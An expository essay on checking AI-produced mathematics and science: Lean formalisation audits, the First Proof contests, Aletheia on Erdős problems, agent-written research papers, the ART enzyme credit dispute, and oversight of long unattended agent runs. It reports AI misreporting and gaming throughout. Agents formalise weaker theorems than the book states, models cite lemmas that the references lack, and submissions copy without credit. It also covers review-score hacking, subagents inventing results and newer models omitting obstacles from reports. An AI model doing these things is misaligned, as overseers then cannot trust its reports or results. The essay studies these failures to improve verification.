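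| Project | Statements judged | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 95 | 42% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% |
| Combinatorics | 1,438 | 18% |

The M2F figure measures something different from the others because, for all but 30 of its statements, the judge compared the Lean with M2F's own description of that Lean. The audit would therefore miss any case where the Lean and the description contained the same misreading of the book.

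Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the numerical analysis statements by hand to see what the failures looked like. The most common fault was leaving something out. For example, one definition in the book introduces three related quantities, and the agents had defined only one. In other cases the agents had added assumptions. One theorem in the book has no condition on the size of a certain matrix, but the Lean version covers only matrices within a certain bound. Another theorem concerns a type of n × n matrix for every n, but the agents had proved it only for n = 1 to 7, as seven separate theorems.

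Each of these Lean statements is correct but leaves out part of the book's theorem, so the kernel accepts its proof. The agents could describe the theorem as "formalised" in their final report, and only a reader who compared the Lean statement with the book would notice the omission.

The researchers checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all ten passes but only eight of the ten failures. In one disputed case, the book defines a matrix as stable if some constant bounds all of its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and users add "there exists a constant" when they need it. This style is common in Mathlib, but the judge mistook the input for an extra assumption. If only four in five failures are real, the failure rate for numerical analysis drops from 42% to about 34%, although ten cases are too few to be confident in that figure. The researchers did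 not regrade any statements from the other two projects.

As a cross-check, DeepSeek's model translated the Lean back into English without seeing the book, and a model from OpenAI compared the translation with the original. The failure rates were almost the same, at 40%, 26% and 19%. But two methods can have similar failure rates and still disagree about many individual statements. On the combinatorics book, the two methods agreed on 78% of the statements, while two judges who failed 18% and 19% of them at random would agree on about 70%.

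Meek and colleagues suggest that the numerical analysis project did worst because Mathlib covers so little of the subject. That is plausible, but the projects also reviewed their work differently. Gloeckle and colleagues had an agent compare the statements in each change with the book before accepting it. In the numerical analysis project, the reviewing agent scored how much progress each round of work had made. This difference may explain some of the gap in results, and a project can fix its review process much sooner than anyone can fill in Mathlib.

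### Left to Solve

Left to Solve, a website built by an 18-year-old engineering student in France, opened on 26 November 2026 and let anyone with a subscription to a coding agent add to the number of claimed solutions. Users connect Claude Code, Codex or a similar agent, which picks an open problem, works on it and submits a proof for Lean to check. Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve* reported that the site listed more than 60,000 problems, and that most of those solved so far came from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

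By 30 November, the site claimed 2,616 solutions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems*. The site's categories for results include proofs awaiting review, results that mathematicians already knew and solutions to misstated problems. Its activity page records cases in which an agent gave a valid proof for an incorrectly formulated question.

Neither Tom's Guide nor IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) gives the size of each category or says how many of the 2,616 have survived review. IBTimes UK cautions against treating the total as thousands of confirmed breakthroughs. One would also expect a large share of the claims about encyclopedia conjectures to fail. There are far too many of these conjectures for experts to have checked each Lean statement in advance, and hundreds of agents were searching them at once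 for anything they could prove.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. Kommersant's report of 29 November still listed the Riemann hypothesis among the site's unsolved problems, eight days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified its proof.

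## Checking proofs written for human readers

Many AI proofs are never translated into Lean. The translation can take far longer than finding the proof, and Mathlib still lacks the basic theory of some fields. In such cases a specialist has to read the argument and look for mistakes, as journal referees do.

Referees also have to judge things that Lean cannot check. Someone may have proved the result already, or the proof may use someone else's idea without credit. Even a correct and original proof can be of little use if nobody can understand why it works.

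### How a fluent proof hides a gap

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten problems from their own research and commented on the best answers they got from GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. One problem is about surfaces in four-dimensional space built from flat faces that satisfy a geometric condition called Lagrangian, with exactly four faces meeting at every corner. The question is whether one can always smooth such a surface without breaking the condition.

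In one answer, the model correctly smoothed the surface near each corner. To join the pieces, it assigned every edge and every corner its own small region and wrote that these regions could be chosen not to overlap. This is impossible because every edge runs into a corner.

Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the problem, knew the proof had a gap before he found it. The model's proof moved the neighborhood of each corner and edge into a standard position without addressing whether these moves were compatible, and he knew they might not be. Finding the exact sentence where the argument failed still took a careful reading. The proof can be repaired, but only with a lot of calculation.

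Another problem asks for a single function that works for every member of a large family of representations. Some answers constructed a different function for each member, which is much easier and already well known. In some of these cases, the model's answer included a note that it solved a weaker problem. In the others, the reader would have to notice that the function changed from one member to the next, because every line of the calculation could still be correct.

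### The first round of First Proof

The organisers wanted problems that a model could not look up. Each had a proof of about five pages or less, and none of the full proofs was online, although Martin Hairer's homepage had a very short sketch of one. GPT-5.2 Pro found the sketch and cited it as a detailed proof. The organisers published the questions in early February 2026 with the answers encrypted, then released the answers on 13 February. Anyone could take part. There were no rules about human help and no official grades.

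OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model that was still in training. The company first thought six of the attempts were probably right, then dropped problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. That left problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, which agrees with Liu's count of about five accepted solutions. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it for clearer versions of some proofs after hearing from experts. For some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI's account does not name the model's tools.

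According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the other submissions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work an AI had done by itself.

A company that makes programming tools submitted an entry for Problem 6, set by Daniel Spielman of Yale. Assigning a number to every point of a graph gives each edge a value, the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set of points is ε-light if, whatever the numbers are, the edges inside it account for at most a fraction ε of the total value of all edges. Spielman asked whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every graph with n points has an ε-light set of at least cεn points, for every ε between 0 and 1.

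The constant cannot be more than 1/2. Suppose the graph consists of separate pairs of points, each joined by one edge. If a set contains both points of a pair, one can choose the numbers so that only this edge contributes to the total. For ε below 1, an ε-light set therefore has at most one point from each pair, so at most n/2 points, and letting ε approach 1 gives the bound. In the organisers' tests, GPT-5.2 Pro's response gave this upper bound along with a statement that it could not answer the question. Gemini's response was presented as a full proof, but after some correct statements it became very vague about how to finish. Spielman thought it unlikely that anyone could turn the approach into a correct proof.

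Cursor's founder, Michael Truell, said in a post that the company's coding agents solved problem 6 in four days without any hints. *A Coding AI Just Solved a University Math Problem?*, from gu-log, retells the post. Truell said the software was the same as in an earlier experiment, in which the agents built a web browser. Cursor says that experiment ran for almost a week and produced over a million lines of code, and that hundreds of its agents can work on one shared copy of a project at the same time. According to Truell, the agents' solution to problem 6 was stronger than the official one, which might mean that it gave a larger value of c.

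This would be a good example of a programming harness being used for mathematics if the evidence for it were stronger. The retelling does not include the proof or mention any mathematician who had checked it. It dates from March, when the official solution had been online for weeks, and omits when the run started and whether the agents could search the web.

### Thirty referees at Harvard

For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all the systems themselves and arranged for experts to grade the answers (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). *Nature* called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

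Three of the four systems were harnesses from universities: ProofCouncil, the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The four systems produced 39 submissions of up to 12 pages each. The 40th is missing because the service error stopped ProofCouncil on problem 6.

Thirty referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. At least two of them read each submission, under a code name such as Ocelot or Badger that hid which system had written it. If a proof had a mistake, they had to ask themselves whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction. If so, it needed minor revisions, and otherwise major ones or rejection. A correct and comprehensible proof could not receive less than minor revisions, however bad its writing or references. The editors then settled on one verdict for each submission:

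| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two grades count as a pass. Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass, and 17 of the 39 submissions passed. The UCLA harness, which also ran on GPT-5.5 Pro, passed on the same five problems as the plain model but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed on two more, problems 3 and 5. Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its team reported that timeouts had corrupted part of its run.

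These results are weak evidence about the effect of shell access, because ProofCouncil had other advantages over the plain model besides its Codex agent. Seven out of ten is also not a success rate for ordinary lemmas, because several models had failed on all ten problems in earlier tests with a 30-minute limit, and the organisers had discarded two others after models traced them to the literature.

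How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had worked seriously for four or five months on the question behind problem 6 of this batch, on lattices. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11, and the referees found the proof essentially flawless. Larry Guth estimated that problem 4 had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, and all four systems failed on it. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* concluded that language models were becoming useful but "deeply flawed" assistants.

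### Lemmas that the references do not contain

The referees noticed that the systems often explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the difficult ones. In problem 3, several nonnegative weights add up to 1, and each is switched on independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the active weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

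Some values of p are easy to rule out. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two weights are on. This has probability 0.352, which is too small. The same three weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. The hard part is proving the inequality for smaller p.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both claimed to have done so for every p up to 1/3. Each reduced the problem to two lemmas, similar in both submissions, and cited published work that contained neither. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. They also pointed out that a slightly weaker form of the corresponding lemma in ChatGPT's proof would give a version of Csóka's conjecture, which is open, so the step ChatGPT justified with a citation might be harder than the original problem.

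ProofCouncil's solution to this problem passed, although it didn't fully answer the question. It ruled out all values of p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, or 2/k with k at least 6. The result for 2/k appears to be new. The human solution was also partial. It covered all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ using a connection to another conjecture, and ProofCouncil had missed that connection.

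On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to a paper by Guth himself. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented result was essentially the one the model was supposed to prove. All three specialists recognised this.

The mistake on problem 5 was subtler. The question is whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-term distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held for every starting state, but the result allows exceptions with total probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty. The referees said a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. ProofCouncil solved the problem by directly estimating the troublesome term in the equation. Its argument was new and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

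ProofCouncil's own critic wrongly accepted its solution to problem 8, which rests on an unproved claim. The human referees thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a long time on it they had only some ideas for a proof.

### Who gets the credit

Richard Schwartz had recently proved a conjecture, open for almost 50 years, about the shortest strip of paper that can form a Möbius band. For problem 2, he changed the setting so that a model could not simply quote his theorem. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of them never cited his paper, although their submissions used its labels for parts of the figure. One of these submissions, ProofCouncil's, also followed some passages line by line. The third system, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, cited the paper only as background to the other half of the argument.

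All three submissions passed because their mathematics was correct. The organisers said that a similar submission from a person would have been flagged for plagiarism. Abouzaid and colleagues list missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 submissions. The grades therefore measure correctness much more than scholarship, and a journal would have judged several of the passing proofs more harshly.

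Tamara Kolda had a better experience with problem 10 of the first round, which asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI solution in the organisers' tests needed less computation than her own. Its main idea seemed obvious to her afterwards, but she had not thought of it. She searched for the idea and found it in a 2016 preprint that the model had not cited. She planned to use parts of the solution in her own work and to give better credit than the model had.

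A missing reference does not prove that a model copied an idea, but the model may have learned the idea in training and reproduced it with no record of the source. Google DeepMind's mathematicians call this "subconscious plagiarism" and encountered it in a large test of their own.

### Four new answers in 200

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia to 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia works in ordinary language. One part generates a solution, another checks it for errors, and a third revises it until it passes the check or the attempts run out. The agent has Google Search, a web browser and Python, but its developers do not describe it as having a shell. Python made little difference to its calculation errors.

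The checker approved 212 solutions. Mathematicians then read them all, at first quickly and often outside their own specialities, to leave a manageable number for the experts. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and sorted the rest as follows:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
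| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

The largest group consists of proofs that the agent's own checker had approved. The next consists of proofs that solve a different problem from the one intended, as a Lean proof does when its theorem is misstated. When a question was ambiguous, the agent tended to choose the easiest interpretation, even if an expert could see at once that Erdős had meant something else.

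Among the nine known results, the agent had looked up five solutions and found the other four independently. One of those four, problem 1089, had been answered by a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors did not seem to know that Erdős had asked the question. Of the four new results, two settle a whole problem and two settle one part of a problem. (The paper's text also counts problem 935 as new, but its summary table lists it as a rediscovery.)

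Feng and colleagues call their count of new results an upper bound, since an earlier solution may still turn up. They doubt that any of these results would make a research paper without further work, and conclude that many of the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. Newer models would presumably produce fewer wrong proofs, so the 2% is weak evidence about current systems. The test does show that checking whether a result is new can require a lot of reading, even when the proof is short and fairly elementary.

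Search also changed the mistakes the readers had to look for. Without it, the model invented papers, which are easy to detect. With search and training in how to use it, the model usually cited real papers but sometimes misreported them. One solution relied on a "classical result" from a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but does not contain that result. A referee therefore has to check the contents of a cited paper as well as its existence.

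### What a solution is worth

Tao says most of the public debate is over versions of one conjecture, that some AI tools can do some research-level mathematics at some cost and with some supervision. He argues that mathematicians could largely carry on as before if even the weak versions were false. He points to First Proof as an independent assessment, although he was also a principal investigator on the UCLA entry. The second round is good evidence for a weak version, since experts accepted proofs of unpublished results, but it does not settle how much such proofs are worth.

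OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture is the strongest evidence for the enthusiasts' view, though OpenAI did not disclose what tools the model used. Adamczewski and Bloom list it as one of three AI solutions to famous Erdős problems that had been the subject of many papers, and they call the three together a watershed. They also warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to known methods that everybody had missed.

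Critics worry more about what the solutions lack. Tao fears getting answers without the understanding that used to come with them, and the referees at Harvard saw some of this. One said that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's flawless proof about lattices followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another found the UCLA harness's proof of the same result so unmotivated that it was hard to check line by line.

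Some AI proofs have given mathematicians ideas they could use. When an earlier Google model solved a problem about certain constants in arithmetic geometry, the mathematicians who had posed it preferred the model's proof to their own and used it instead. Aletheia later worked out these constants in general, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that the mathematicians did not know. All the mathematics in the resulting paper came from the AI.

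In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen responds to a result in his own field with awe and with excitement about what else AI may teach him. But he complains that the write-up does not put its new ideas first, and adds, "Yes, there's a Lean proof. But that doesn't give me any understanding." He also wonders what he will do once AI has answered the handful of favourite problems he has spent 15 years thinking about. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that some people see an existential threat to mathematics.

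*Even more on AI and math* describes a similar case without an agent. Its author had made only partial progress on two of his own open problems with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell then solved one of them on the first attempt with the same model, after suggesting which of two likely routes it should try first. The model ran for nearly an hour and wrote more than seven pages. The author found that length unfortunate when he tried to understand the proof.

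One reader can manage seven pages, but there are too few readers for everything AI can now write. At Harvard, thirty referees spent two days on 39 submissions, or about a day and a half of specialist time per submission. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, some of which the company soon began to withdraw. Refereeing them all at the Harvard rate would take about 1,100 days of specialist time, even if they were all as short as the Harvard submissions. Lean can save some of this work by checking correctness, but someone still has to compare each result with the literature and decide whether it is interesting.

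Peer review in mathematics was already slow before mathematicians used AI, and Feng and colleagues say it typically takes more than a year. A quarter of new preprints in August acknowledged AI use, which may have been anything from a literature search to the main proof. Feng and colleagues wrote the final versions of all their papers themselves, including the one whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. They argue that only people can be authors, because an author has to answer for everything in a paper, including whether it gives proper credit.

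## Scientific problems that no proof checker can settle

A referee can check a mathematical proof by reading it. A scientific paper also depends on data, the code that processed them and often laboratory work, so its result may be wrong even if a reader finds no fault in the text. An agent working on a scientific problem has no proof checker to confirm its answer. It might instead compare its output with that of a trusted program, test a method on unseen data, repeat an experiment or ask an expert, but wrong work can pass any of these tests.

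### A trusted program to compare with

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a cosmology program in a few days, and there was an unusually clear way to test it. Mishra-Sharma (2026), who ran the project at Anthropic, describes it in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*. He knows the subject in outline but says he could not have written the program in a reasonable time.

A Boltzmann solver starts from small variations in the early universe and follows photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through a set of coupled equations to predict how strongly the cosmic microwave background varies across the sky at each angular scale. Cosmologists compare these predictions with measurements from surveys like Planck to work out, for example, how much dark matter there is.

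CLASS and another established program, CAMB, already do this. Claude's version was supposed to have all of CLASS's features and also be differentiable, meaning that it calculates how the prediction changes when any input changes slightly. This makes finding the inputs that fit the measurements much faster. Specialists had built differentiable solvers with some of CLASS's features, typically over months or years.

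The target was to agree with CLASS to within 0.1%, about how closely CLASS and CAMB agree with each other. Mishra-Sharma reports agreement only to within 1% and says the solver is not ready for production use because it is not accurate enough in every regime. Claude itself reconstructed the graph of the solver's accuracy over time.

He and Claude wrote the plan together and revised it after a first attempt at the solver. He then left the agent running on a computing cluster and followed its code changes, sometimes on his phone. He wanted to see how far the agent could get with minimal guidance from a non-expert, but he doesn't say how often he intervened.

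Claude confused gauge conventions, which are different choices of coordinates that give different numbers for the same physical situation. It also lost hours to simple bugs. A less obvious mistake was that, for a while, Claude compared its program with CLASS at only one set of cosmological parameters, which weakened the test.

The invented example below shows why that matters. Both functions calculate how fast the universe was expanding, relative to today, when distances were a fraction `a` of their present size. The second mistakenly divides the term for the curvature of space by `a` instead of `a` squared.

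```
$ cat expansion.py
def reference(a, matter, curvature):
    vacuum = 1 - matter - curvature
    return (matter / a**3 + curvature / a**2 + vacuum) ** 0.5

def agent(a, matter, curvature):
    vacuum = 1 - matter - curvature
    return (matter / a**3 + curvature / a + vacuum) ** 0.5

for curvature in (0, 0.1):
    print(curvature, [round(f(0.5, 0.3, curvature), 4)
                      for f in (reference, agent)])

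$ python3 expansion.py
0 [1.7607, 1.7607]
0.1 [1.8439, 1.7889]
```

The standard model of cosmology assumes that space is flat, so the usual settings have a curvature of 0. The two functions agree exactly there, and no test at those settings would reveal the bug. At a curvature of 0.1, they differ by 3%.

An agent under pressure to reach a target could also add a correction factor that cancels the error only at the tested settings. Mishra-Sharma does not report that Claude did this. Tests at random settings that the agent cannot see in advance would catch both problems.

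Even perfect agreement would show only that the new program reproduces CLASS, including any mistakes in it. The method also works only if someone has already solved the problem, so the project is closer to formalising a known proof than to settling a conjecture.

### Data that the agent has not seen

A new method has no existing program to match, so researchers in machine learning develop it on one part of their data and test it on the rest. A program that has only memorised its examples will then do badly.

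This protection weakens each time someone uses it. Suppose 50 programs guess at random on the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right, but there is a 76% chance that at least one of them will. An agent that tries 50 versions of a method and reports the best could announce an improvement that doesn't exist. (Real versions of a method resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller.)

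Jr. AI Scientist, an earlier system from November 2025, had a search loop of roughly this form. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave it a published machine-learning paper and its code. The system listed the paper's limitations and proposed an improvement, which Claude Code implemented. The system revised the program for up to 50 rounds, stopping when a version beat the original, and wrote a paper about the result. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, could edit files but not execute them, so the surrounding software ran the experiments.

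DeepReviewer, an automatic reviewer, gave these papers a score of 5.75, compared with at most 3.30 for earlier systems. But Miyai and colleagues warn of "review-score hacking", in which a system raises its score without doing better science. They also struggled to ensure that the papers cited earlier work properly and interpreted their results correctly, and to detect descriptions the system had made up. They cite an earlier analysis by Luo and colleagues of four other ways AI-run experiments can mislead: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing a metric, and selecting results after seeing them.

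### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Developers can also send an agent's paper to human reviewers, and sometimes do. However, acceptance at a conference depends partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. As with open problems, developers may also announce only the successes.

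In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents could not look up the answers. To get better-informed judges, they asked researchers who had written the submissions, and had spent months on the same questions, to grade the results.

One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and had a Linux machine, web access, six days, $3,000 for the language model and a separate allowance for graphics processors.

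The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing system directory. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The graders still rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the table paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the persona experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand", and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The agent appeared to have hand-picked its five main traits, it gave little justification for its small training set, and one of its measures may have been circular. Its method also had no advantage over an existing one when both had the same capacity.

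On the table question, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper presented this as its main finding. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called it a "proof by example" fallacy. In Lean, the unproved step from a few failures to a general impossibility would have been a `sorry`, which the compiler would have flagged.

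Both graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable, and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble began when those hypotheses failed. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and never started afresh. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. (In PostTrainBench, a contest in training small models, people had to keep prompting GPT-5.5 to use the time it had left.)

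The personas agent reproduced its finding on language models of several sizes and from two families, but repeating the experiments did not fix their weak design. When the agent then gave a rival method the same training budget, the comparison overturned the paper's main claim.

Each agent could consult a critic that saw only the finished paper, as well as outside reviewing tools. The critic never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. One outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Since every draft was poor, the experiment cannot show whether the critic would have recognised a good paper.

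None of this looks like cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went against those claims. Subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, all of which the main agent caught before the final draft. People intervened to repair a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable version of each paper.

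To test whether the harness had caused the earlier agents' failure, the team gave the table question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found a dataset with a real change in the data, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial ones, but it made no new contribution either.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach. The lead researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have pushed one towards its negative result. The study also predates the strongest current models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with some newer ones.

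### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In biology, an agent's finding usually needs a laboratory experiment to confirm it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and that scientists later turned into a gene-editing tool.

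In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used Claude Code to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they gathered more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidate systems and chose about twenty for closer study.

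One agent looked at the DNA beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria, and noticed a series of repeats, each about 200 letters long. A gene for an unknown protein lies nearby. Anthropic named the combination ART. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, in The Indian Express, notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. The novelty claim applies to the repeats and the second protein.

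The company's scientists then looked at data from a 2022 experiment in which one of these viruses infected bacteria, and found many small RNA molecules made from the repeats. They also put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw similar molecules. These results confirm that cells copy the repeats into RNA, but not that the enzyme is active, that it uses the RNA or that the system can edit genes. Testing those claims would require different experiments.

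Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already made the same discovery. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year ago, using the same 2022 data. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts. If he is right, the two groups' agreement about the RNA is not independent confirmation, because both analysed data from the same experiment.

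Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Both sides could be telling the truth, because Mestre's work was unpublished and a literature search could not have found it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot prove that the company took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

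Dated drafts could establish whether Mestre was first, but not what Claude had learned in training. Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence on the second question. The session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and remarking on the repeats, and the researchers found signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. So the model could have spotted the pattern from the data alone, though its training may still have made it more likely to look there or to treat the repeats as interesting. Anthropic could search its training data for the drafts and publish the result, but outsiders would have to trust the search.

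The agents' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the people around them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's statement that its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory work. But those instructions included the choice of reverse transcriptases. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that experts at the top of their field had guided the agents, and he counts four senior molecular biologists among the paper's six authors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, so several groups may have been close to this kind of finding.

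First Proof avoided some of this uncertainty by keeping its solutions offline until the contest was over. A biologist who uses a chatbot to edit a thesis lacks this protection, and may not be able to prove afterwards where an idea ended up.

### What carries over from mathematics

Much of the working method carries over from mathematics to other sciences. Progress files, subagents and independent recalculation are as useful in cosmology as in number theory, and agents can search a protein database as persistently as they search for graphs or matrices. Finkelstein credits them with this kind of needle-in-a-haystack search rather than with imaginative breakthroughs.

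Without a proof checker, rejecting bad ideas takes more time and computing power and is less reliable. An agent writing Lean can try hundreds of proofs of a lemma, and the compiler will reject every wrong one. The personas agent's last experiment took nine hours on three graphics processors and showed that one method had failed. Six days would be enough for sixteen such experiments in a row. A better-designed experiment might also have given a different answer, whereas a proof that Lean has accepted does not need repeating.

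People also have to judge more of the work than they do for a formal proof, where they can concentrate on the final statement and the definitions behind it. The faults in the two rejected papers lay in the choices of data, measures and comparisons, which the agents had made throughout the project.

Progress in mathematics may therefore be weak evidence of progress elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. A conjecture already stated in Lean is about as well specified as a task can be, whereas the agents had to decide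 for themselves what would count as an answer to the two NeurIPS questions.

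## Overseeing agents that run unattended

A formal proof leaves people much less to judge than a scientific paper does. But even if a computer checks the final proof, people may still need to watch how the agent finds it.

The argument is sound for the theorem itself. A proof's validity depends on its contents, so the kernel would accept the same file from an expert, a student who guessed, or an agent that had first tried 650 bad ideas. If Comparator runs on a separate system, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's honesty either. Close supervision can also do harm. Claude found the solution to Knuth's problem on its 31st exploration, so a supervisor who lost patience and stopped it after the 25th would have prevented it from getting there.

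But the check covers only the file. An agent with a shell can overwrite someone's data, fill up a shared computer, spend thousands of dollars or post a draft on a public website and still produce a valid proof. Agents also often fail to produce a proof. In GPT-6 Astra's benchmark run on the 68 Erdős conjectures, nearly all the attempts ended without one. After such an attempt, the owner is left with the bill, any changes the agent made and the agent's own account of what happened.

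That account may mislead. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to safety documentation quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator thezvi. Lean exposes a false claim that a proof is finished, but it is less help with a report from the middle of a run. "40 of 41 lemmas proved" can be true and still misleading if the last lemma is the original theorem in different words, and the owner may pay for another week because of it. The agent in the Fermat project that insisted on the wording "proved on prove2me" until a recheck gave its team a much better basis for deciding what to do next.

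### What a supervisor can see

Long runs produce more text than anyone can realistically read. The zeta-zero result took 31 million output tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading full-time would need nine months to read them, and about 150 years to read the six billion tokens of the Fermat run. Smaller projects can also produce too much to read when combined. Liu lists individual runs of five hours, 20 hours and about five days, and reports that OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 attempted problems.

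In ordinary programming, people are much more involved in the agent's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each meaningful decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each message from a person led Claude to take about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

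At ten actions per message, the 2,400 shell commands in the second zeta session would have needed about 240 messages. Anthropic doesn't say how many Sumner sent, but he also left most of the planning to the coordinator. The 70% and 20% figures come only from sessions where a person and Claude took turns. Anthropic left out unattended use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, so nobody has comparable figures for runs like this one.

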